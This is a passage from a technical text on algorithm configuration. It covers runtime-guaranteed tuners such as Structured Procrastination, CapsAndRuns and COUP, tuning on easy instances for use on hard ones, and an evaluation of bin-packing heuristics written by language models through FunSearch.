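On the example with three configurations, all runs fail until the limit reaches 8 milliseconds, so every configuration's average climbs to about 4. C3 then solves about 80% of its instances in 5 milliseconds, and its average levels off at about 5.6, while the averages of C1 and C2 keep rising. Once both are above C3's average, the method runs only C3, and a user who stopped it at this stage would get C3 with a δ above 0.2. C3's queue gradually fills with slow instances, and the longer limits for these raise its average until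 the method returns to C1 and C2. With a limit of 16 milliseconds, C1 solves every instance in 10 milliseconds. C3's average passes 10 when its slow instances run for up to 32 milliseconds, and the method eventually selects C1.

The method doesn't return the configuration with the lowest average runtime, because a few slow runs just before the end could make a thoroughly tested configuration rank below one that has hardly been tested.

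The length of the queue determines δ. If a configuration has tried k instances and its queue has q places, at most about q of the k can still be unfinished. The method reports δ = √(1 + ε) · q/k, with

q = (12/ε²) · ln(3βnk²/ζ),

where n is the number of configurations and β is the number of doublings between the shortest and the longest time limit. In the example, with ε = 0.2, ζ = 0.1 and β = 20, each queue starts with about 2,250 instances. To reach δ = 0.01, the winning configuration would have to try about 1.16 million.

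With probability at least 1 − ζ, the method returns an (ε, δ)-optimal configuration after a total running time of order

OPT · n/(ε²δ) · ln(βn/(ζδε²)).

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that any method needs time of order OPT · n/(ε²δ) in the worst case. It has to test n configurations. For each one, it takes about 1/δ runs to get one slow run, and about 1/ε² slow runs are needed to estimate how common they are. For 1,000 configurations, an OPT of 10 seconds, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 290 days of processor time, ignoring constant factors.

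If there are too many configurations to try them all, the method tries a random sample and no longer aims to match the fastest fraction γ of all configurations. A random sample of 299 configurations has a 95% chance of including at least one of the fastest 1%.

### LeapsAndBounds and CapsAndRuns

LeapsAndBounds guesses OPT, starting with a low value θ. It tests every configuration on b instances with a total time budget of bθ. A configuration that uses up the budget must average at least θ, so the method gives up on it for the time being. If any configuration finishes within the budget, the method returns the one with the lowest average. Otherwise it doubles θ and tries again. Weisz and colleagues prove a running time of order

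OPT · n/(ε²δ) · ln(n · ln OPT/ζ).

The user no longer has to set a maximum runtime, and the logarithm no longer contains ε or δ. If a configuration's runtimes vary little, the method can also stop testing it early, so the number of runs grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Weisz and colleagues compared LeapsAndBounds with Structured Procrastination on stored runtimes of minisat, a solver for logic formulas, using 972 configurations and 20,118 generated formulas. With ε and δ both set to 0.2, LeapsAndBounds needed 934 days of processor time and Structured Procrastination needed 1,850. If the solver could resume stopped runs instead of restarting them, they needed 369 and 1,169 days. Both methods returned the configuration with the lowest average runtime after leaving out each configuration's slowest fifth of instances. A guarantee that allows failure on a fifth of instances is weak for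 this much computing time.

In both running times, OPT is the best configuration's mean runtime with no time limit. If even the best configuration never finishes on one instance in a million, OPT is infinite and the guarantees give no finite bound. The CapsAndRuns algorithm (Weisz, Gyorgy and Szepesvari, 2019) replaces OPT with the best capped mean. It first estimates a time limit for each configuration that is long enough to finish all but a fraction δ of instances. Then it races the configurations under these limits and drops one as soon as the lower confidence bound on its mean exceeds the upper bound for the best.

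LeapsAndBounds and CapsAndRuns need ε and δ in advance, whereas Structured Procrastination keeps improving its guarantee until the user stops it. *Procrastinating with Confidence* (Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues, 2019) keeps this advantage and is faster when many configurations are bad. It chooses the next configuration by a lower confidence bound on mean runtime instead of the average, so it soon stops running slow ones. *ImpatientCapsAndRuns* (Weisz, György and colleagues) adds a check to CapsAndRuns that rejects clearly bad configurations after a few runs. The check saves the most time when only a few configurations are good.

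### Finding candidates in an infinite parameter space

Random sampling fails when the good configurations fill only a tiny part of the parameter space. In the previous section's branching example, the only good weights lay between 0.40 and 0.41, and 299 random values would probably include one. If the interval were a hundred times narrower, the tuner would need about 30,000 values, and the interval can be even narrower than that.

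Balcan and colleagues use the training instances to find the candidates. Their method works when each instance's loss is piecewise constant in the parameters, as it is for the branching weight. Each round t has four steps:

1. Set the limit on the loss to 2^t and draw a new sample, large enough to estimate the expected capped loss of every parameter value.
2. Divide the parameter space into regions in which all values have the same capped loss on each sampled instance.
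3. Keep every region whose values solve at least a fraction 1 − 3δ/8 of the sample within the limit.
4. For each region kept, calculate the average loss with the slowest 3δ/8 of instances cut off. Let T be the lowest such average so far.

The method stops once 2^(t−3) · δ is at least T, where t is the number of the next round. Any value outside the kept regions failed on more than about δ/4 of the instances under the last limit, 2^(t−1), so its average loss is at least about (δ/4) · 2^(t−1) = 2^(t−3) · δ. Such a value therefore cannot be much better than the best value already found. The method returns one value from each kept region, and the user can pass this finite list to CapsAndRuns. With high probability, the final choice is within a factor 1 + ε of the best value in the whole infinite space, where the comparison uses δ/4 instead of δ/2.

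For the branching example, the method needs on the order of 1/(δη)² instances, ignoring logarithms, where η is the smaller of 1/9 and ((1 + ε)^(1/4) − 1)/8. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 2.9 million. This is much better than the best earlier bound for this problem, which grew with 4ⁿ for n variables, but it is still far from practical. Ten instances are almost always enough to find the good interval in this example.

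### A bounded utility of time

An accepted failure fraction is a crude way to describe what a user wants, because a run that ends just after the time limit counts the same as one that never ends. In *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) instead have the user specify a utility function u(t), which gives the value of a solution found after t seconds. The function starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows, and tuning aims to maximise expected utility. It can reflect a deadline or the price of computing time.

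Suppose the delivery firm's dispatcher can wait at most a minute for a route, and the route's value falls steadily to zero over that minute, so u(t) = 1 − t/60, with t in seconds. Configuration A has an expected utility of 0.967. B has 0.982, and it remains better unless it fails on more than 1.7% of instances. A sample with no failures gives B a utility of 0.983, which is only 0.001 too high. When the loss was mean runtime, the generalisation gap for such a sample was infinite.

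The user still has to choose a deadline, because this utility is the mean runtime with a captime of 60 seconds, on a different scale. With a deadline of more than 1,001 seconds, A would be better. But the deadline now depends on the firm's needs rather than on the computing time available for tuning.

The error in an estimated utility has two sources. One is the finite sample. The other is the captime κ used in tuning, because an unfinished run could still have had a utility of up to u(κ). With n configurations, a simple method that runs all of them on m instances finds one within ε of the best if

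m ≥ 2 · ln(2n/ζ)/(ε − u(κ))².

For 1,000 configurations, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, the firm needs 2,120 instances if u reaches zero at the captime. Some utilities never reach zero, such as one that Graham and colleagues use in their experiments, which equals 30/t after t = 60 seconds. With this utility and a captime of 600 seconds, the firm needs 8,478 instances. Raising the captime to 3,000 seconds reduces that to 2,617, but each run may take five times as long.

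*Utilitarian Procrastination* finds a suitable captime as it goes. It starts with short runs and doubles a configuration's captime when unfinished runs cause more uncertainty than the sample size does. It drops a configuration once its upper confidence bound is below the best configuration's lower bound.

This method needs a fixed list of configurations. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) introduces COUP, which keeps adding random configurations as it runs. COUP always runs the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound, so it doesn't spend extra time confirming that a configuration is bad. With probability 1 − ζ, its choice is within ε of the best configuration tried, and a new random configuration would beat all of those tried with probability at most γ. Both ε and γ shrink as the search continues.

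The most recent version of COUP is the first method with such guarantees to perform about as well as SMAC, a leading tuner without them. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, compared the two on four solvers for logic formulas and 20 instance sets, with 96 hours of tuning per combination. They made four changes to COUP. First, they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter bound for utilities near 0 or 1. For example, a utility with a mean of 0.98 has a standard deviation of at most 0.14, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for 0.5. Second, each step runs both the configuration with the best average so far and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Third, the method uses the results to decide when to add new configurations, so the user does not have to set a schedule in advance. Fourth, a statistical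 model suggests half of the new configurations. The other half are still random, which preserves the guarantee on γ but requires about twice as many configurations for the same γ.

### Fresh instances or a fixed set

Liu and colleagues object that Structured Procrastination, LeapsAndBounds and CapsAndRuns look for configurations that do well on the input instances, while users care about new ones. The theorems for these three methods don't have this limitation, because they all assume a supply of new instances.

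| Method | Instances that the theorem assumes |
|---|---|
| Structured Procrastination | an endless random sequence, the same for all configurations |
| LeapsAndBounds | new draws in each phase, added to the earlier ones |
| CapsAndRuns | new draws for as long as the race continues |
| Balcan and colleagues' search for candidates | a new sample in every round |
| Utilitarian Procrastination and COUP | an endless random sequence |

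Some of these methods repeat an unfinished run with a longer time limit to learn more about the same instance, but they don't count the repeat as a new instance. If the instances are freshly drawn, the guarantees apply directly to the instance distribution and bound the excess risk, measured by capped runtime or utility.

The objection holds for many applications, where the user has only a fixed set of instances. For these, Kleinberg and colleagues and Weisz and colleagues define the instance distribution as a random choice from the set. The theorems then describe only empirical risk, as with FocusedILS on a fixed training set. Suppose the set has 100 instances and B solves all of them. Structured Procrastination can then run for years and return an ever smaller δ for B, even though B fails on one new instance in a thousand.

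Realistic instance sets are often too small for the theorems. In the minisat experiment, the formula for LeapsAndBounds allows up to about 64,000 instances per configuration in the first phase alone, three times as many as the benchmark contains. Early stopping usually reduces this number. Graham and colleagues tuned on at most 2,000 instances per set, and their confidence bounds apply to new instances only if no configuration is given a repeated instance that is counted as new.

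A fixed set of instances also limits what the user can conclude about rare failures. If a configuration chosen in advance solves all of 2,000 instances, the user can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.15% of new ones. If the tuner chose it from 1,000 configurations, this bound rises to 0.5%. For the delivery firm's 25 days, the two bounds are 11% and 33%.

The bounds of Liu and colleagues cover a fixed set only because they assume a bounded loss. The same approach works for runtimes if they are scored with a bounded utility. With 2,000 instances, each used once per configuration, and a utility that reaches zero at the captime, the simple method finds a configuration whose utility is within about 0.10 of the best of 1,000. Structured Procrastination couldn't give a useful guarantee from the same 2,000 instances, because its queues start with 2,250 instances even when there are only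 three configurations.

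## Tuning on small or easy instances for use on large or hard ones

Every guarantee so far assumes that the training instances come from the same distribution as the instances the heuristic will be used on. Some users can't meet this condition because their real instances are so hard that each run takes hours, and a tuner needs hundreds or thousands of runs, so tuning could take years. These users tune on smaller or easier instances and hope that the tuned heuristic also works well on the real ones.

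The delivery firm might have 100 addresses on an ordinary day and 2,000 on the days before Christmas. Suppose configuration A takes n²/10,000 seconds to plan a day with n addresses, and configuration B takes n/50 seconds.

| Addresses | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 200 | 4 s | 4 s |
| 400 | 16 s | 8 s |
| 2,000 | 400 s | 40 s |

However many 100-address days the firm tunes on, it will choose A, which takes ten times as long as B before Christmas.

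### Sampling error and distribution shift

Let P be the distribution that supplies the training instances and Q the one that the heuristic meets in use, with population risks R_P and R_Q. Let S(θ) = R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ) be the rise in a configuration's expected loss between P and Q. If c is the chosen configuration and b is the best one under Q, the excess risk R_Q(c) − R_Q(b) is the sum of two parts:

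- sampling error: R_P(c) − R_P(b), which is at most 2ε under uniform convergence and which more training instances reduce;
- distribution shift: S(c) − S(b), which remains even if the firm knows R_P exactly.

In the example, the sampling part is 1 − 2 = −1 second, because A really is better on small days. The shift part is 399 − 38 = 361 seconds. If the rise were the same for all configurations, it would make the forecast wrong but would not make the choice of configuration any worse.

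A general limit on S uses the *total variation distance* T between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of instances. By definition,

S(θ) = Σ ℓ(θ, x) · [Q(x) − P(x)].

Over the instances that are more likely under Q, the differences Q(x) − P(x) add up to T. Over all others they add up to −T, because both distributions sum to 1. If the loss lies between 0 and H, the sum is therefore largest when the loss is H on every instance that Q favours and 0 elsewhere, which gives HT. The opposite case gives −HT. Hence

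|R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ)| ≤ H · T,

and the excess risk under Q is at most 2ε + 2HT.

This bound is useful when most instances stay the same. If 95% of next year's days come from the old distribution and 5% are of some new kind, T is at most 0.05, and no configuration's risk can change by more than 5% of H. But ordinary days and Christmas days have no instance in common, so T is 1 and the bound is H, which adds no information because every risk already lies between 0 and H. T would also be 1 if every day had exactly 100 addresses this year and 101 next year, although the best heuristic would hardly change. The firm can't estimate T by comparing lists of past days, since two months from the same distribution will almost never have an identical day in common.

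*Importance weighting* is meant to correct the shift instead of bounding it. The firm multiplies each training loss by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of R_Q for any configuration fixed in advance. Suppose 10% of the training days are snowy but half of the future days will be. Snowy days get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56. By a common rule of thumb, 25 weighted days are only as informative as 9 days drawn from Q. Because weighted losses can reach 5H, Hoeffding's inequality requires 25 times as many instances for the same guarantee.

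The method requires a known ratio Q(x)/P(x), and every instance that can occur in use must have some chance of occurring in training. Christmas days have probability zero under P, so no weighting of ordinary days can represent them.

### Tuning on easy instances and selecting on harder ones

In *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, Styles, Hoos and Müller wanted to tune the travelling salesman solver LKH for instances with several thousand cities. LKH's default configuration can take hours on such instances, and a single run of the tuner ParamILS on them would have taken up to a year. They therefore tuned on instances with 200 to 1,500 cities, which the default solves in less than a minute. The tuned configurations did very well on these but were often worse than the default on the large ones.

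They then made 300 separate tuning runs of 24 hours each. The best of the resulting configurations was 3.19 times as fast as the default on the large instances. Tuning on easy instances could thus find good configurations, but the scores on those instances didn't show which ones they were. The remedy was to change only the final choice:

1. Run the tuner many times on easy instances, so that each run supplies one finalist.
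2. Run every finalist on instances of intermediate difficulty.
3. Choose the finalist that does best on those.

Styles and colleagues also tested this method on CPLEX, using wildlife corridor planning problems, and on Fuego, a program that plays Go. Fuego chooses moves by simulating games, and they used 10,000 simulations for the easy setting, 100,000 for the intermediate and 300,000 for the hard. The table shows median results on the hard instances for equal total computing time. For LKH and CPLEX, the number is the default's penalised average runtime divided by that of the chosen configuration. For Fuego, it is the chosen configuration's win rate against the default, relative to the default's own.

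| Solver and computing time | Tune and select on easy | Tune on easy, select on intermediate | Tune and select on intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH, 100 days | 0.61 | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| CPLEX, 5 days | 2.36 | 2.64 | 1.98 |
| Fuego playing black, 150 days | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Fuego playing white, 150 days | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Tuning on easy instances and then selecting configurations on intermediate ones worked better than tuning on intermediate instances directly, probably because the direct search could try fewer configurations in the same time.

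Selecting LKH configurations on easy instances led to overtuning. When the computing time rose from 20 to 100 days, the chosen configuration's speed-up factor grew from 3.26 to 4.88 on the easy instances but fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on the hard ones. Noise alone would shrink the speed-up on new instances, but it is unlikely to turn a nearly fivefold speed-up into a slowdown, so the main cause is probably distribution shift, which more easy instances would not have fixed.

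LKH's default took 350 to 580 seconds on each intermediate instance. This was longer than its average of about 240 seconds on the hard set, though a few hard instances took more than 2,900. The instances used for selection thus fell within the range of solving times in the test set, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a user who can tune only on instances easier than the ones they need to solve.

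Styles and Hoos (2013), in *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, reduced the computation needed for selection by racing the finalists on intermediate instances from easiest to hardest, so that most weak finalists drop out before the slowest runs. For LKH with 100 days of computing time, this raised the median speed-up from 2.10 to 2.29, equal to that of a hypothetical "oracle" that always picks the finalist with the best test score. They also point out that a tuner that always found the configuration with the best score on the easy instances would have missed every LKH configuration that did well on the hard ones.

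Better selection can't help if the finalists are all poor. When SMAC tuned CPLEX for 40 days on easy instances from a woodpecker conservation problem, even the oracle's median choice was slightly slower than the default. For Lingeling, a solver for logic formulas, the oracle's median gain was at most 8%. Styles and Hoos suspect that few or no configurations are much better than Lingeling's default, because its developer had tuned it extensively by hand for the same competition instances.

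Eggensperger and colleagues give a different example with Lingeling, reconstructed from an earlier study of a mixed set of industrial instances. That study tuned on the instances that reference solvers could solve within the captime and tested on the rest. When Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Lingeling with SMAC using this split, it became faster on the training instances but not on the test instances. The rank correlation between the tuned configurations' training and test scores was only 0.15.

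They blame both the mismatch between the two sets and the variety of instances within them, but the experiment can't separate these causes. A random split of the same instances could separate them, because it would remove the mismatch and keep the variety. The correlation may also be low partly because all these configurations were tuned on the same training set, which probably left little variation in their training scores.

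Failed runs give a tuner little information, so users may want to drop hard instances. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend choosing instances and a captime so that the starting configuration solves at least about 75% of the instances, but they warn that removing the unsolved ones can bias the set towards easy instances.

### When a mismatched training set does better

*Can We Use Small/Easy Problems to Tune Algorithms for Large/Difficult Problems?* (2019) tested whether training instances should resemble the real ones as closely as possible, using travelling salesman instances. One experiment varied the number of cities and another varied their spatial layout. In each, the researchers tuned one algorithm for every group of instances and then tested all of them on every group. The best algorithm for a group was often one tuned on a different group. In several cases, the best algorithm for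 a given size had been tuned on smaller instances.

Chance would produce this result if all the tuned algorithms were equally good, because with ten groups the one tuned on the matching group would come first only a tenth of the time. A tuner that had unlimited instances from the matching distribution and searched perfectly would find the best configuration for that distribution, so no mismatched training set could beat a matching one. When a mismatched set wins, the reason must be sampling error, an incomplete search or noise in the test.

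The difficulty of the training set may explain some of these cases. *Training Sets for Algorithm Tuning* (Alkhalifa and Corne, 2021) used instances with the same number of cities and varied only the layout. The algorithm tuned on a layout tended to be the best one for that layout when the training sets were suitably difficult, but if the target layout was not particularly difficult, training on another layout could produce a better algorithm for it.

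A likely reason is that configurations perform almost equally well on easy instances. Suppose one configuration beats another by 0.005 on the firm's easy days and by 0.05 on hard days, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. With 25 easy days, the firm picks the better configuration about 60% of the time, and with 25 hard days more than 99% of the time. Training on hard days is then the better choice even if the firm will only face easy ones. If the ranking reversed between easy and hard days, training on hard days would usually lead the firm to pick the worse configuration for easy ones.

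The evidence on difficulty is mixed. The studies that measured difficulty all used *fitness-distance correlation*, which indicates how closely a solution's quality reflects its distance from the best solution. The 2019 study found that difficulty had no effect on how well tuning generalised. Alkhalifah (2024) extended this work to vehicle routing in the thesis *Training sets for algorithm tuning* and linked harder training sets to better performance. For the travelling salesman problem, this link appeared only when the instances had two regions. Matching the training distribution again gave no advantage. Alkhalifah cautions that the synthetic instances were much simpler than real ones.

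### When transfer across sizes is proved

Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and Vitercik (2024), in *From Large to Small Datasets*, prove that for some clustering algorithms, performance on a small instance sampled from a large one predicts performance on the full instance. Clustering means dividing n points into k groups. The loss is the share of points placed in a different group from the one an expert would choose.

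The *k-means++* algorithm picks k centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. The first centre is random, and each later one is drawn with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. Running the algorithm on a sample can fail because it is sensitive to outliers. Chatziafratis and colleagues instead draw m · k points and choose each later centre by stepping through m of them, with rules that favour distant points. Let n be the number of points in the full data, and let Z be n times the highest probability that any single point can have of becoming the next centre. If m is of order Z · log(k/ε), the expected loss of this version is within ε of that of k-means++ on the full data.

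Z lies between 1 and n. With ten groups, ε = 0.05 and Z = 20, about 1,060 points are enough, ignoring constants, whether the full dataset has ten thousand points or ten million. A single extreme outlier can push Z close to n, and the guarantee then requires a sample about as large as the dataset.

For a second method, *Gonzalez's heuristic*, Z equals n because it always picks the point farthest from the existing centres. The proof therefore covers only a smoothed version, which picks a point at distance d with probability proportional to exp(βd). If no two points are farther apart than R, Z is at most exp(2βR). This bound is about 7 for βR = 1 but about 22,000 for βR = 5.

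*Single linkage* repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the closest pair of points, so deleting one point in a chain can change the result. The required sample size depends on how well separated the final groups are. If the smallest gap between groups is 11 times the longest step needed to get from point to point within a group, Chatziafratis and colleagues' condition requires at least a tenth of the data, ignoring logarithms and constants, and more if one group is very small. They also construct datasets for which samples of this order are necessary.

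In experiments on images of handwritten digits, 5% of the points were enough to show that k-means++ was more accurate than Gonzalez's heuristic. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to two algorithms for *max-cut*, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. One is the Goemans-Williamson algorithm, which first solves an easier problem called a semidefinite relaxation. *Subsampling Semidefinite Programs and Max-Cut on the Sphere* (Barak, Hardt and colleagues, 2009) had already shown that this relaxation has nearly the same value on a suitably large random part of the graph as on the whole graph. The 2009 paper contrasts this with linear programs, which integer-programming solvers use as relaxations.

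These proofs don't cover the delivery firm, because its ordinary days are not random samples of its Christmas days. The firm could draw 200 of the 2,000 addresses from a past Christmas day, but neighbouring stops would then be about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart. A rule limited to swaps between stops less than a kilometre apart would behave quite differently on the sample. The theorems also concern solution quality, so the firm could not have used them to foresee A's runtime.

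### Extrapolating the best setting

If the best parameter value changes steadily with size, a user can try to predict it for large instances. Mascia, Birattari and Stützle did this for the quadratic assignment problem in *Predicting parameter configurations for tuning effective algorithms on very large instances*. The problem is to place facilities so that goods travel as little as possible. Their heuristic has one parameter, which balances improving the current solution against exploring new ones.

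They fit a formula for the best parameter value as a function of instance size and computing time, and choose the time limits for the small instances as part of the same fit. A small instance with a short time limit can imitate a large instance, because the heuristic has little time to explore either. The fit minimises the difference in solution quality between the predicted setting and the best setting for the same time, and it can give very small instances less weight. The predicted settings were extremely close to the best ones on very large instances.

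Fitting such a formula would be harder with several interacting parameters. The user also has to choose its form. If the best swap limit is 500 for 50 addresses, 1,000 for 100 and 2,000 for 200, a straight line predicts 20,000 for 2,000 addresses. A curve that levels off above 200 addresses would fit the same three points but predict a lower limit.

### Checks before trusting transfer

The firm can first test whether configurations keep their ranking as instances grow. It could run 50 configurations on days with 50, 100 and 150 addresses and compare the rankings of the better ones. If the correlation between rankings falls as instances grow, that is a reason not to rely on small instances.

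A ranking that is stable across the tested sizes can still change at larger ones. A beats B at all three sizes, but its runtime rises from 25% of B's to 50% and then 75%. If this trend continues, B will overtake A at 200 addresses. The firm should therefore check how the differences between the leading configurations change with size, as well as their order.

The ranking should also be checked on the computer used in practice. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers for logic formulas on two kinds of machine. Minisat-HACK-999ED came first on rented cloud machines, but clasp did on a university cluster.

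The most direct check is to run a few finalists and the default on some real instances. By the paired-comparison formula from earlier, about eight instances are enough to detect a difference as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences, with 5% significance and 80% power. For three finalists and the default, this takes 32 runs, which is probably feasible for the firm even if each takes an hour. Eight instances are too few to distinguish two finalists of similar quality, but they would probably reveal a configuration ten times as slow as the default.

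## Bin-packing heuristics written by language models

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the heuristic and the tuner only set its parameters. A language model can also write the heuristic. Every program it might write is then a configuration, so there are enormously many. Yet researchers have often used only 5 or 20 training instances to choose among such programs.

The best-studied example is *online bin packing*. Items arrive one at a time, and the packer must permanently place each one in a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what comes next. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The delivery firm faces this problem if parcels come off a conveyor belt straight into vans. Two standard rules are *Best Fit*, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, and *First Fit*, which uses the oldest bin with room. Both open a new bin only if no open bin has room. The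 loss in this section is the percentage by which the number of bins exceeds a lower bound, such as the total size of the items divided by the capacity.

### How FunSearch evolved its rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch in 2023. A fixed piece of code does the packing, and the language model writes only a function that scores each bin for the arriving item, which then goes into the bin with the highest score. The search repeats three steps:

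1. FunSearch shows the language model some of the best functions so far and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new function on every training instance.
3. It stores the function with its average result, in one of several populations that evolve separately.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that the model was Codey, from the PaLM 2 family, and that designing one heuristic takes millions of queries.

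One search used 20 training instances of 120 items, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. Another used 5 instances of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a roughly bell-shaped Weibull distribution with a mean of about 40 and a bin capacity of 100. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 system, used the same five Weibull instances. It evolves a written description of each idea together with the code, and needs far fewer queries than the other two searches.

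The program from the uniform search scores a bin by the space that would remain in it:

| Space left after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| more than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and placing any item in it leaves at least 50 units free, which scores 0.99. The program therefore never makes a placement that leaves between 8 and 21 units. If no tight fit exists, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

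This helps because no item is smaller than 20. Suppose a bin has 70 units free and an item of 55 arrives. Best Fit may put it there, leaving 15 units that no later item can fill. The evolved rule puts the item elsewhere and keeps the bin for an item of 63 to 70, or for one small enough to leave room for another. This leaves more bins half-empty, so the rule helps only if enough items follow to fill them.

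The Weibull rule is much harder to read. It combines powers of the item size and the free space, then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what it does. Approximately, it uses a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest bin already in use if more than about 20 units would remain free, and opens a new bin if not. The uniform rule works on a similar principle.

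### A bound by program length

The union bound needs a number of configurations, and a language model has no fixed list of programs. Their length can take the place of that number. Suppose a code, fixed before anyone sees the training instances, writes each program as a string of bits, and no program's string is the beginning of another's. If b is the length of a program, the values of 2^(−b) for all programs then add up to at most 1. The union bound can therefore allow each program a failure probability of δ · 2^(−b), and the total stays within δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, this gives

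m ≥ (H²/2ε²) · (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)).

With that many instances, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program of at most b bits has an empirical risk within ε of its population risk. For b = 1,000, H = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 139,000 instances. 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of plain text, whereas the uniform rule takes 25 lines. With 20 instances and 1,000 bits, the bound on the difference between the two risks is 4.2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

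A language model can provide a shorter encoding, in which a program that the model writes with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. This requires the model and its prompt to be independent of the training instances. FunSearch's later prompts are not independent, because they contain the programs that scored best on those instances. So p must be the program's probability under a prompt written beforehand.

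### Why so few instances could be enough

The tuner needs few instances because a rule's loss varies little between them, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that jump between 0 and 1. Packing 120 items fills about 50 bins, so good and bad luck largely average out within a single instance. Suppose a rule's loss has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across such instances. If different stretches of the item sequence contribute roughly independently, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points for instances of 5,000 items. The average loss then has a standard error of 0.45 points over 20 short instances and 0.14 points over 5 long ones.

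Selecting the program with the best score makes it look better than it is, but the best of a million equally good programs with independent errors would look only about 0.7 points too good on the five long instances. The measured gains on new instances were several times larger than that. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared the FunSearch rules with Best Fit on instances with the same size distributions as in training. They also used irace to retune the constants in each rule on five instances from that rule's training distribution.

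| Test instances | Best Fit | FunSearch rule | Same rule, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform, 120 items | 5.81 | 5.30 | 5.71 |
| uniform, 250 items | 6.06 | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| uniform, 500 items | 5.37 | 3.11 | 5.54 |
| uniform, 1,000 items | 4.94 | 2.47 | 5.16 |
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63 | 3.66 | 3.52 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.14 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

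Both original rules beat Best Fit at every size in the table, so the small samples were enough for FunSearch to find rules that improved on Best Fit across its own training distributions. The uniform rule had the narrower margin. At 120 items, the size used in training, it gained only half a point over Best Fit. That is about equal to the standard error assumed above, though comparing rules on the same instances cancels part of that error.

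The uniform rule lost most of its advantage, even at 120 items, when it was retuned on five instances. Either irace chose constants that suited those five instances but not others, or 5,000 evaluations were too few to search about 20 constants. Retuning the Weibull rule, which has only five constants, made almost no difference.

### Tests on twelve other datasets

In their main experiment, Sim and colleagues used 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, leaving out those that matched the uniform training distribution. They compared five evolved rules, three from FunSearch and two from the EoH paper, with five classical ones: Best Fit, First Fit, Next Fit, Worst Fit and Almost Worst Fit. Many of the datasets came from research on packing with all items known in advance, so they shuffled the items in those datasets.

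Best Fit ranked first, with an average loss of 5.85%, and had the lowest loss on ten of the datasets. FunSearch's uniform rule came second. Its Weibull rule was the worst of the ten heuristics on every dataset, with an average loss of 113%. The ranking weights datasets equally, whether they have 10 instances or 3,840, but results this consistent don't depend on the weighting.

The Weibull rule's loss was above 100%, so it must have opened many new bins while older ones still had room. A packer that opens a new bin only when an item fits in no existing bin leaves at most one bin half full or less, so it uses fewer than 2L + 1 bins, where L is the lower bound.

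The uniform rule probably does well because on large bins it behaves almost like First Fit, a sound general rule, and not because the feature that FunSearch discovered works well across many kinds of instance. The rule's thresholds of 7 and 21 are absolute numbers, and many of the test instances have capacities of 1,000 or more. In a bin of 10,000 units, a placement rarely leaves between 8 and 21 units of space, so the discovered feature rarely affects the choice of bin.

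A second experiment supports the view that item sizes are decisive. Sim and colleagues evolved new instances, starting from item sizes between 20 and 100, so that each had a single best rule. They checked how often each other rule came within 1% of the winner's number of bins. The two FunSearch rules trained on uniform sizes did so 20% and 28% of the time, compared with 12% for Best Fit. On the 12 independent datasets, they did so 30% and 27% of the time, compared with 40% for Best Fit.

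### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez tested the uniform rule on 1,000 new instances of 500 items from its training distribution. It used about 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, which agrees with the table above. When they varied the number of items, the rule did worse than Best Fit on instances with fewer than about 90 items. A firm that loads 60 parcels a day would therefore do better with Best Fit, even if its parcel sizes followed the training distribution.

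They then reduced the idea to two thresholds, a and b:

1. If some bin would have at most about a units left, put the item into the tightest one.
2. Otherwise, use First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit among the bins that would have at least about b units left.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

With a = 5, b = 24 and First Fit in the second step, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's uniform rule and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. For the Weibull distribution, with a = 1, b = 21 and Worst Fit, it used 0.12% fewer bins than the FunSearch rule and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. The 0.12% gain is too small to matter much in practice. The larger gains can't be due to one lucky pair of thresholds, because several other pairs did about as well.

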